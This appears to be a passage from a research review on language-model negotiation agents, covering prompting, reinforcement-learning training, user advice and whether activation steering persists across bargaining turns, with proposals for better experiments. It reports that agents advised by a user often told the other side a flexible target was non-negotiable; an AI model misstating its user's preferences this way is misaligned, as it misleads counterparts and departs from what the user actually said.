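In the same study, the disagreeable prompt greatly changed how agents communicated in group coding tasks but had little effect on what they completed. Keluskar and colleagues classified what agents wrote as questions, disagreements, suggestions or acknowledgements of a teammate's contribution. The first three categories rose from 44% to 93% of the total for GPT-4o, but the agents completed almost as many project milestones as before. Keluskar and colleagues argue that code has to meet formal requirements whatever the tone of the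 discussion, while a bargain depends directly on someone's willingness to accept. They didn't classify what agents wrote in the bargaining games, so the results allow a comparison between tasks, but not between words and offers in the same negotiation.

They also conclude that prompting models to be more agreeable has little effect, except on GPT-4o in bargaining, because developers already train models to be agreeable. Their own results for Claude suggest otherwise, since its agreement rate nearly doubled from 31% to 60%. The baseline is uncertain because another table in the paper puts it at 40%, but 60% is well above either figure.

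### Training an agent to hold out

Trained behaviour doesn't depend on instructions at the start of the conversation, but training doesn't guarantee better bargaining. Bergemann and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in two stages on price negotiations of up to ten rounds.

In the first stage, the models imitated another model. DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself, and the researchers cut each negotiation into one training example per turn, with the conversation so far as the input and the next turn as the target. The models therefore practised late turns as well as opening offers. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, they bargained against GPT-4.1 and learned from the results. For each scenario, a model made eight attempts, and the training gave each attempt a score, called its advantage:

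advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

Training makes everything the model wrote in that attempt more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative. The same score applies to every turn, so a foolish concession in round two becomes more likely if the negotiation ends well.

The imitation stage roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but reduced the number of deals. The reinforcement learning stage restored the deals but lost some of the extra surplus. The share counts only completed deals, so doubling it can raise the average over all negotiations by much less. In a made-up example, an agent that gets 20% of the surplus in 95% of negotiations averages 19% overall. If its share doubles to 40% but it reaches a deal in only 50% of negotiations, it averages 20%.

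Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which didn't distinguish between sensibly walking away and irrationally accepting a deal. In about 35% of their scenarios, no price was affordable for both sides, so walking away was often right. An agent trained with a reward like this can learn to accept worse terms in order to close a deal.

Imitation seemed to teach the model a general approach. It made the model's share more similar for cheap and expensive goods, including against opponents it hadn't faced in training.

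### Training that looks ahead

Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, judged each reply by the outcome it was likely to lead to. Their agents learned six negotiation games, including an "ultimatum game" in which the responder could make counter-proposals, which made it a form of alternating-offers bargaining. The games lasted four, six or eight rounds, and the players divided a sum between $100 and $10,000. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model played the proposer, and an untrained copy played the responder.

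The method first collects a batch of complete negotiations. For each of the agent's replies, it calculates

value = 0.9ᵏ × final reward

where k is the number of the agent's turns that remained. In this game, the final reward is the agent's share divided by half the money, so an even split scores 1 and taking everything scores 2. A reply that came two turns before a deal for 60% has a value of 0.81 × 1.2 = 0.97. A second model then learns to predict this value from the conversation and the reply. During training, the agent writes several possible replies, the second model scores them, and the agent learns to favour the higher-scoring ones. Jiang and colleagues repeated the cycle four times, with 400 new negotiations each time.

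The average score in the ultimatum game, which combines the size of the agent's share with the speed of agreement, rose from 0.80 to 0.99. An immediate even split scores 1, and so does a 62% share on the agent's third turn. Jiang and colleagues report that final shares improved even without the penalty for delay, so faster agreement doesn't explain the whole gain.

The ultimatum game gives weak evidence that looking ahead caused the improvement. A simpler method that treated every turn as a separate decision scored 0.94, with a standard error of 0.05, so its shortfall could be due to chance. The game also had only 15 combinations of money and round limit, so the test games can't have been very different from the training ones. The evidence is better in a game where agents divide books, hats and balls. The score there rose from 0.52 to 0.70, while the simpler method reached 0.58. Agents in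 that game learned to reveal less about their own values, use more of what the other side had revealed, and trade items they cared little about for ones they wanted.

In that game and another about camping supplies, the software repeated each agent's private values before every message, because untrained models "drift from their assigned valuations over long dialogues". This explains the design choice but doesn't show how quickly the drift happens. Still, if a model can lose track of the values that determine its payoff, it may be at least as likely to lose track of an instruction to be generous.

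### Advice before bargaining, or throughout?

In all of these experiments, steering was present from the first turn to the last:

| Study | How the steering reached the agent | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and Xu | Stated once in the prompt, which stays in the context | Opening offers, final contract, number of rounds |
| Luca and colleagues | Stated once, with an order to show the emotion throughout | Final price, outcome, average concession |
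| Keluskar and colleagues | Stated once in the prompt, which stays in the context | Outcome, whether any offer moved |
| Bergemann and colleagues | Sustained through changed weights | Final share, deal rate |
| Jiang and colleagues | Sustained through changed weights | Final reward, length |

None of these designs removed the steering partway through, which would be needed to test what remains without it.

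*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) came closer by comparing agents that received a written description of their user's preferences with agents that could consult the user. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user. It discussed the task with the agent beforehand, answered questions during the negotiation, and had to approve the final deal. The main comparison covered 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.7 Plus.

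In an ultimatum game over $100 where players could take turns making proposals, having a user raised the agent's payoff by 25.9% on average, and by at least 17% for every model. The average gain across all seven games was 13.7%. Help from a stronger model can't fully explain these gains, because agents running on GPT-5.6 Terra itself gained 20.8% in the ultimatum game.

Two further conditions varied how much the user took part. The payoffs are averages over all seven games, relative to agents with no user.

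| User's role | Change in payoff |
|---|---|
| Gives only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you" | −0.3% |
| Advises before the negotiation, then gives only neutral replies | +7.0% |
| Advises before and during the negotiation | +13.7% |

The useless replies brought no gain, so the content of the advice mattered, not just the user's presence. Advice given only before the first offer produced about half the gain of advice given throughout. The early advice still affected the final payoff, but that conversation stayed in the agent's context and could have influenced every later turn.

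Agents with an active user also opened more aggressively in several games, and made 5.0 offers on average instead of 2.9. Their average concession was smaller in six of the seven games. Pan and colleagues calculate this average by dividing the distance between an agent's first and last offers by the number of offers after the first, so extra offers shrink it even when the total concession is the same. For example, giving up $20 averages $10 a step over two steps, but $5 over four. The measure shows that agents spread their concessions out, but not whether the influence of the user's advice faded from one offer to the next.

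Agents presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17.35% of negotiations with a user, compared with 2.92% without one. In one case, the user described a figure as a strong target, not a minimum, but the agent told the other side it was non-negotiable. This kind of toughness had almost no correlation with payoff (0.08), while opening offers had a stronger one (0.39).

Some of the gap between 7.0% and 13.7% may come from users rejecting poor final deals, rather than from sustained advice. A user who takes part throughout can refuse the final deal and send the agent back to bargain, while one who gives only neutral replies is unlikely to refuse. An experimenter could separate the two effects by letting a user advise only at the start but actively decide whether to accept the final deal.

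## Does activation steering last inside a negotiation, and how could one tell?

The most direct experiment so far used two-turn negotiations and steered a buyer agent on one turn, both or neither. Steering made the buyer much more polite but had no detectable effect on prices or agreements. The experiment can't show whether the politeness outlasted the steering, and its results are evidence against the claim that the effects compound. A better test would put steered and unsteered agents in the same situation partway through a negotiation and record their offers as well as their words.

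### Finding where to add the vector

Chebrolu and colleagues first posted the experiment in November 2025. Their method, STAR (Steering via Attribution and Representation), estimates which layer and tokens matter most for the desired behaviour, then adds the steering vector only there.

The estimate uses 64 short prompts that each stop just before a revealing word. In one, a buyer asks to pay $120 for something listed at $150, and the reply begins "That's definitely". A cooperative speaker would continue with *possible* and an uncooperative one with *impossible*. The researchers run the model on this prompt and on a mismatched one, and score each activation:

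score ≈ (activation in the matching run − activation in the mismatched run) × g

Here g is how much the model's preference for the right word changes when the activation rises by one unit. If an activation is 3 in the first run and 1 in the second, and g is 0.4, its score is (3 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.8. When the scores were added up within each of the model's 32 layers, layer 2 had the highest total for counter-offers and layer 4 for politeness. The influential tokens were spread across the whole prompt, whereas in emotional conversations they were mostly among the last 15.

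These prompts show where the model selects an agreeable word, but it may select a price elsewhere. Similarly, the steering vector could make a buyer more polite, more willing to pay, or both, given the examples it was built from. These were at least 11 cooperative and 11 uncooperative messages, which GPT-4 expanded from one handwritten pair. In that pair, the cooperative buyer asks about "meeting somewhere around $70", while the uncooperative one offers $60 and refuses to go higher.

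### Turns, not agents

The negotiations start from Craigslist Bargain, a dataset of haggling between buyers and sellers. Each simulation picks up a dialogue after the seller has lowered the price and the buyer has replied. A Mistral-7B seller and a Llama-3.1-8B buyer then take turns writing five new messages, starting with the seller. The multi-turn experiment used 515 dialogues.

The buyer therefore speaks twice, and each condition name has one letter per buyer turn, U for unsteered and S for steered. SU, for example, is a buyer steered on its first turn only. Some table captions in the paper describe UU and SS as "both agents" unsteered or steered. Those captions conflict with the paper's description of the procedure and with its statement that only Llama ever received the vector.

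Chebrolu and colleagues conclude that steering works within each agent separately and not through the pair. The four conditions can't test that because nobody steered the seller, but they can test whether steering on the first turn still has an effect on the second, which is more useful here.

### More polite, for about the same price

A program checked the buyer's text for six features of polite or blunt language:

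| | UU | SU | US | SS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 18% | 39% | 44% | 51% |
| Hedging | 25% | 34% | 43% | 48% |
| Apology | 10% | 19% | 28% | 36% |
| Indirect requests | 12% | 26% | 39% | 45% |
| Direct wording | 47% | 35% | 26% | 21% |
| Dismissive wording | 22% | 17% | 12% | 8% |

All six differences between UU and SS are statistically significant. Cramér's V, which measures the strength of an association from 0 to 1, was 0.31 for apology, 0.34 for gratitude and 0.36 for indirect requests. By the usual conventions these are moderate effects.

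Final prices were close to those in the original dialogues. The buyer paid 0.25% less under UU and 0.71% less under SS, a difference of 46 cents on a $100 item. The agreement rate was 4.80 under UU and 6.64 under SS. Neither difference between UU and SS is close to significant. If the agreement rates are percentages, they amount to about 25 and 34 deals out of 515, but the paper also reports a rate of 0.78 from its tuning runs, so the scale is unclear. The program identified agreements crudely, by searching for keywords in the seller's last message.

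Steering improved the price when the buyer wrote only one reply. Unsteered buyers paid 0.31% more than in the original dialogues and steered buyers 0.52% less. This difference was significant, but the sample was ten times as large as in the multi-turn experiment, which may have been too small to detect an effect of that size. The seller's prompt may also have contributed to the one-reply gain, because it instructed the seller to consider a sensible counter-offer if the buyer was polite and to stay firm if the buyer was rude.

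The price under SU is the most important for testing persistence, because a difference from UU would mean that one steered message had affected the deal. The paper's tables list prices for the other three conditions but not for SU.

### Did the effects compound?

Chebrolu and colleagues write in the main text that steering's effects "persist and compound across turns". Their most striking evidence comes from emotional text-message conversations, where expressions of gratitude rose by 0.021 in the single-turn experiment and by 0.45 to 0.49 in the multi-turn one, about 20 times as much.

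Those gains are relative to a separate baseline, not to UU. In the multi-turn conversations, 33% of baseline replies had positive sentiment, compared with about 78% under both UU and SS. Since the increase also occurred under UU, without the vector, the vector can't explain it. Gratitude rose from 19% to between 64% and 68%. If UU was at the bottom of that range and SS at the top, steering added four percentage points.

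Three people also rated a sample of the emotional replies from 1 to 5. The overall averages were 3.44 for SS, 3.37 for SU, 3.16 for US and 3.08 for UU. SU scored highest for naturalness (3.88), which Chebrolu and colleagues take as a sign of "representational momentum", meaning a steered trait persists without further steering. But none of the multi-turn differences was significant, and some conditions had as few as 10 rated replies.

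The negotiations allow a more direct check because their multi-turn results can be compared with UU, and they show nothing close to a 20-fold increase. Steering raised indirect requests by 26 points when the buyer replied once and by 33 points when it replied twice. For gratitude, the increases were 29 and 33 points. Steering reduced direct wording slightly less when the buyer replied twice.

For all six features, steering both turns had a smaller effect than the two one-turn effects added together, whereas compounding would have produced a larger one. For indirect requests, steering only the first turn added 14 points and steering only the second added 27, a total of 41, but steering both added 33. In the appendix, Chebrolu and colleagues write that the effect of steering "does not compound or suppress across turns". They add that a ceiling on the behaviour could have hidden an interaction,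 which is possible, although none of the polite features appeared much more than half the time.

### Did anything last after the first turn?

The best evidence for persistence is the difference between UU and SU. Five of the six features differed significantly, and gratitude was 21 points higher under SU. The interpretation depends on which text the program scored. The paper describes scoring both individual turns and the buyer's combined replies, but doesn't specify which the table reports.

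If the table covers only the second turn, one steered message had a substantial effect on the next, unsteered one. If it combines both turns, SU should fall about halfway between UU and SS even if the effect vanished as soon as steering stopped, because half of the text came from a steered buyer. The halfway point for indirect requests is 28.5%, and SU scored 26%. Gratitude exceeds the halfway point, and the other five features fall slightly short of it. Reporting the second turn separately would distinguish a lasting effect from an average of the two turns.

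The experiment still shows that a vector made from a few examples can change how a model haggles in hundreds of other dialogues. With only one steered message, SU also scored about the same on all six features as a buyer told to be polite throughout, which is notable whichever text the program scored.

Unlike in a strict alternating-offers game, the buyer's messages in these dialogues don't have to contain an offer, neither side is penalized for delay, and the exchange stops after five messages whether or not there is a deal. The buyer also inherits a negotiation in which the seller has already conceded. The buyer has only two turns, too few to reveal slow decay in the steering effect.

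The newest related work studies tasks other than negotiation. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026) steers cooperating agents so that they keep to their assigned jobs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, steered a model in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. They gave it a history of 5 to 24 rounds that they had written themselves, and measured only its next choice.

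### Give both agents the same history

A test of whether steering lasts has to separate a change in the agent from a change in its situation. Suppose a steered agent A opens by offering B $55 out of $100, and B asks for $60. An unsteered A opens by offering $40, and B asks for $70. In round three, the steered A offers $48 and the unsteered A offers $45. The effect of steering seems to have shrunk from $15 to $3, but the steered A faced a lower demand. If both versions of A instead continue from the same record, with the $40 opening and the $70 demand, and the steered A offers $57 while the unsteered A offers $45, steering still raises the offer by $12.

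Yao and colleagues used this approach in their game about adapting a product, continuing one buyer's conversation twice and changing only whether the seller had adapted the product. An experimenter could likewise continue a negotiation twice from round three, changing only whether the steering vector is on.

To find out what an earlier message contributes, the experimenter has to edit the transcript. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took finished conversations in which users revealed a task bit by bit, replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and replayed the same user messages. Performance rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they replaced one reply at a time in conversations that had gone badly, most replacements changed nothing, but in 64% of the conversations, replacing at least one of the replies helped. For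 one model, they also replayed unedited conversations, because results can differ between runs even when nothing is changed.

Replaying fixed messages leaves out the other party's reaction, which is a serious limitation in bargaining because a generous opening may matter mainly by leading B to ask for less, or for more. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) included such reactions. It rewrote one worrying chatbot message, kept everything before it the same, and let a simulated user continue both versions of the conversation while scoring the next five replies. In a negotiation, replaying fixed messages would measure the lasting effect on the agent, while letting B respond live would measure the effect on the deal.

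### Steer one turn, the other, or both

The four conditions in the STAR experiment are the right ones, provided that the experimenter measures the later turn separately. These invented figures are A's offers to B in round three, after steering in round one, round three or both:

| | Vector off in round 3 | Vector on in round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Vector off in round 1 | $45 (UU) | $52 (US) |
| Vector on in round 1 | $49 (SU) | $56 (SS) |

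The first steered turn has a lasting effect of $4, and the second has an immediate effect of $7. These add up to the full $11 difference between UU and SS, so the effects did not compound. An SS offer of $62 would have been evidence that the two turns reinforced each other. Measuring SU again in round five would show whether the $4 effect had decayed.

The effect of steering a model once can last at least to the end of its reply. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, compared steering throughout a reply with steering only at its start, using four models and five tasks. Adding the vector at a single token often kept much of the effect and did less damage to the model's other abilities. It could even affect the format of a final answer given after reasoning. The altered activations and the text they produced could both have carried the effect forward, but if the software clears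 its cache between rounds of a negotiation, only the text reaches the next round.

Steering applied throughout a conversation can also weaken, so it needs its own comparison. *DIAL* steered a model at every token in ten-turn conversations. From the second turn on, the model expressed the chosen concept less strongly than when it received the same requests on their own.

The STAR negotiations may also fail to separate one-time from sustained steering. The paper's main table indicates that the vector is applied to every token in the prompt, but another passage limits it to the last 15 tokens. If every token is steered, steering on the second turn also changes how the model processes its own first message. Experimenters should state which tokens they steer and keep that choice the same in every condition.

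### Allow for negotiations that end early

Steering can make some negotiations end sooner, which changes which agents are left in later rounds. Suppose ten steered agents never change their offers. Five offer $60, which the other side accepts immediately, and five offer $50, which the other side keeps rejecting. Ten unsteered agents offer $40 in every round, and the other side never accepts. In round one, the steered agents offer $55 on average, $15 more than the unsteered agents. By round three, only the steered agents offering $50 are left, so the difference is $10. The effect of steering appears to have decayed, even though no agent changed its offer.

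Average final prices have a similar problem when steering prevents deals. Angry buyers in the experiment by Luca and colleagues almost never reached a deal, so their average price comes from very few negotiations. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang and colleagues) ends each model's line in its chart of average offers at that model's average closing round. This leaves out the later rounds, which are the least representative, but doesn't correct for negotiations that ended earlier.

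One remedy is to fill in the missing rounds. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots respond to users who become emotionally attached to them, ran conversations of up to 12 turns. Of the 80 conversations with each model, 74 with Gemini 3 Flash ended early because they had reached the most extreme behaviour tested, and 71 with Claude Haiku ended in a refusal. The researchers recalculated all the results in two ways. The first repeated each conversation's last score for the missing turns. The second filled those turns with zeros if the conversation had ended in a refusal, and otherwise with the highest score reached. In the bargaining example, repeating the last offer restores the $15 difference. That figure is still partly an assumption, because nobody knows what those five agents would have offered in round three.

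Another remedy gives a range instead of a single estimate. Suppose that 90 of 100 unsteered negotiations reach round three, but only 60 of 100 steered ones do. In that round, the steered agents offer $52 on average, while 30 unsteered agents offer $40, 30 offer $45 and 30 offer $50. About 30 of the unsteered offers come from negotiations that steering would have ended, but we don't know which. Removing the 30 highest leaves an average of $42.50, and removing the 30 lowest leaves $47.50. Steering therefore raises the average offer by between $4.50 and $9.50 in negotiations that would have reached round three either way.

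Statisticians call these limits Lee bounds. They assume that steering can shorten a negotiation but never prolong it. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) used them in an experiment with people, where 7% to 17% of each group dropped out. It found that dropout alone couldn't have reversed its main results.

Starting every agent from the same recorded history largely avoids the problem, because the experimenter decides which negotiations reach round three.

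### Hold the counterpart fixed

When the opponent is also a language model, it can react to the steered agent's tone, which makes it hard to tell whose behaviour has changed. Suppose a steered buyer and an unsteered one both bid $220, but the steered buyer's message is friendlier. The seller might respond to the friendlier message by dropping its price to $260 instead of $280, so the steered buyer gets a better price even though it bid the same amount.

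The simulator in *TERMS-Bench* prevents this. It sets a seller's next price by the rule

pₖ = pₖ₋₁ − λ(pₖ₋₁ − r) + noise

where r is the lowest price the seller will take and λ is the fraction of the remaining distance it concedes. With r = $200 and λ = 0.2, and ignoring the noise, a seller at $300 moves to $280 and then $264. A language model writes the seller's message only after the rule has fixed the price. The buyer's wording therefore can't affect the price, or whether the seller accepts. Zhang and colleagues also reuse the same limits and random draws for every agent.

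The simulator responds to offers, and its λ can fall when the agent makes large concessions. If a generous bid reduces λ to 0.1, the seller moves only to $290, and from then on the steered and unsteered buyers face different prices. Matched histories are therefore still necessary with a fixed counterpart.

A fixed counterpart also prevents two language models from gradually mirroring each other. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, greatly reduced this mirroring by relabelling the transcript for each agent to mark each message as the agent's own or its partner's. Experiments with a live counterpart should therefore use the same transcript format in every condition.

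A simulator that ignores tone can't measure how tone affects a deal, which may be the main way politeness helps. The experiment therefore needs both a simulator, to test whether the agent's own offers stay different, and a live model, to test whether the difference matters.

### Try vectors that mean nothing

Adding any large vector can disturb a model's behavior. If a generosity vector raises round-three offers by $8 and random vectors of the same length raise them by $6 on average, only $2 of the increase is specific to generosity. STAR had no random-vector control. It compared its steering with no steering, a prompt, and the same vector applied everywhere.

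Random vectors don't always have an effect this large, but they can't be assumed harmless. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction reduced the behaviour of interest by 6.6 to 7.8 percentage points at high strengths. The intended direction moved it by 18 to 34 points more than the random one did. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tried three random vectors, which had erratic effects with no consistent direction.

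*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also uses two stricter controls. One is a vector built from the same examples with their labels shuffled, and the other is a set of vectors that disrupt unrelated answers as much as the real one does. The real vectors moved behaviour by an average of 0.124 on the paper's measure, while all three controls stayed near zero. In a persistence test, the controls should follow the same schedules as the real vector, because repeated disturbance alone could make an agent's later offers more erratic or repetitive.

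Before the long experiment begins, an experimenter should also confirm that the vector changes offers in a single decision, then keep that same vector throughout. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated their extraction with new examples, they got a direction almost unrelated to the original. Fixing the model's activation along the original direction controlled its choice, but fixing it along the new one had little effect.

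### Record what the agent offers and would accept

Suppose steering makes an agent's messages two points warmer on a seven-point scale in rounds one, three and five, while its effect on offers falls from $12 to $6 to $1. Researchers would detect this difference only if they recorded both messages and offers, which is easy with the tool calls that Bergemann and colleagues used.

Offers alone can still be misleading, because a deadline can change them while the trait stays the same. Luo and Laban measured drift by asking an agent the same questions before and during a conversation. In bargaining, the experimenter could copy the conversation at each round, make the agent a final offer of $30 in the copy, and then discard the copy. If a steered responder refuses this offer 80% of the time in round one and 40% in round five, while an unsteered one refuses 10% both times, the trait has weakened.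 The test can't affect later turns because it never appears in the real negotiation.

Measuring steering's effect on text quality also requires an unsteered comparison. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* points out that repetition measures tend to rise as a conversation gets longer, even without steering, because there is more earlier text to match.

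Offers from the same negotiation aren't independent evidence, and *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) warns that treating every turn as a separate observation can greatly overstate how much evidence a study has. Fifty negotiations with five offers each give 250 offers. If any two offers from the same negotiation have a correlation of 0.8, the standard correction divides 250 by 1 + 4 × 0.8, which leaves the equivalent of about 60 independent offers. Running more negotiations would therefore add far more evidence than adding rounds to each one.
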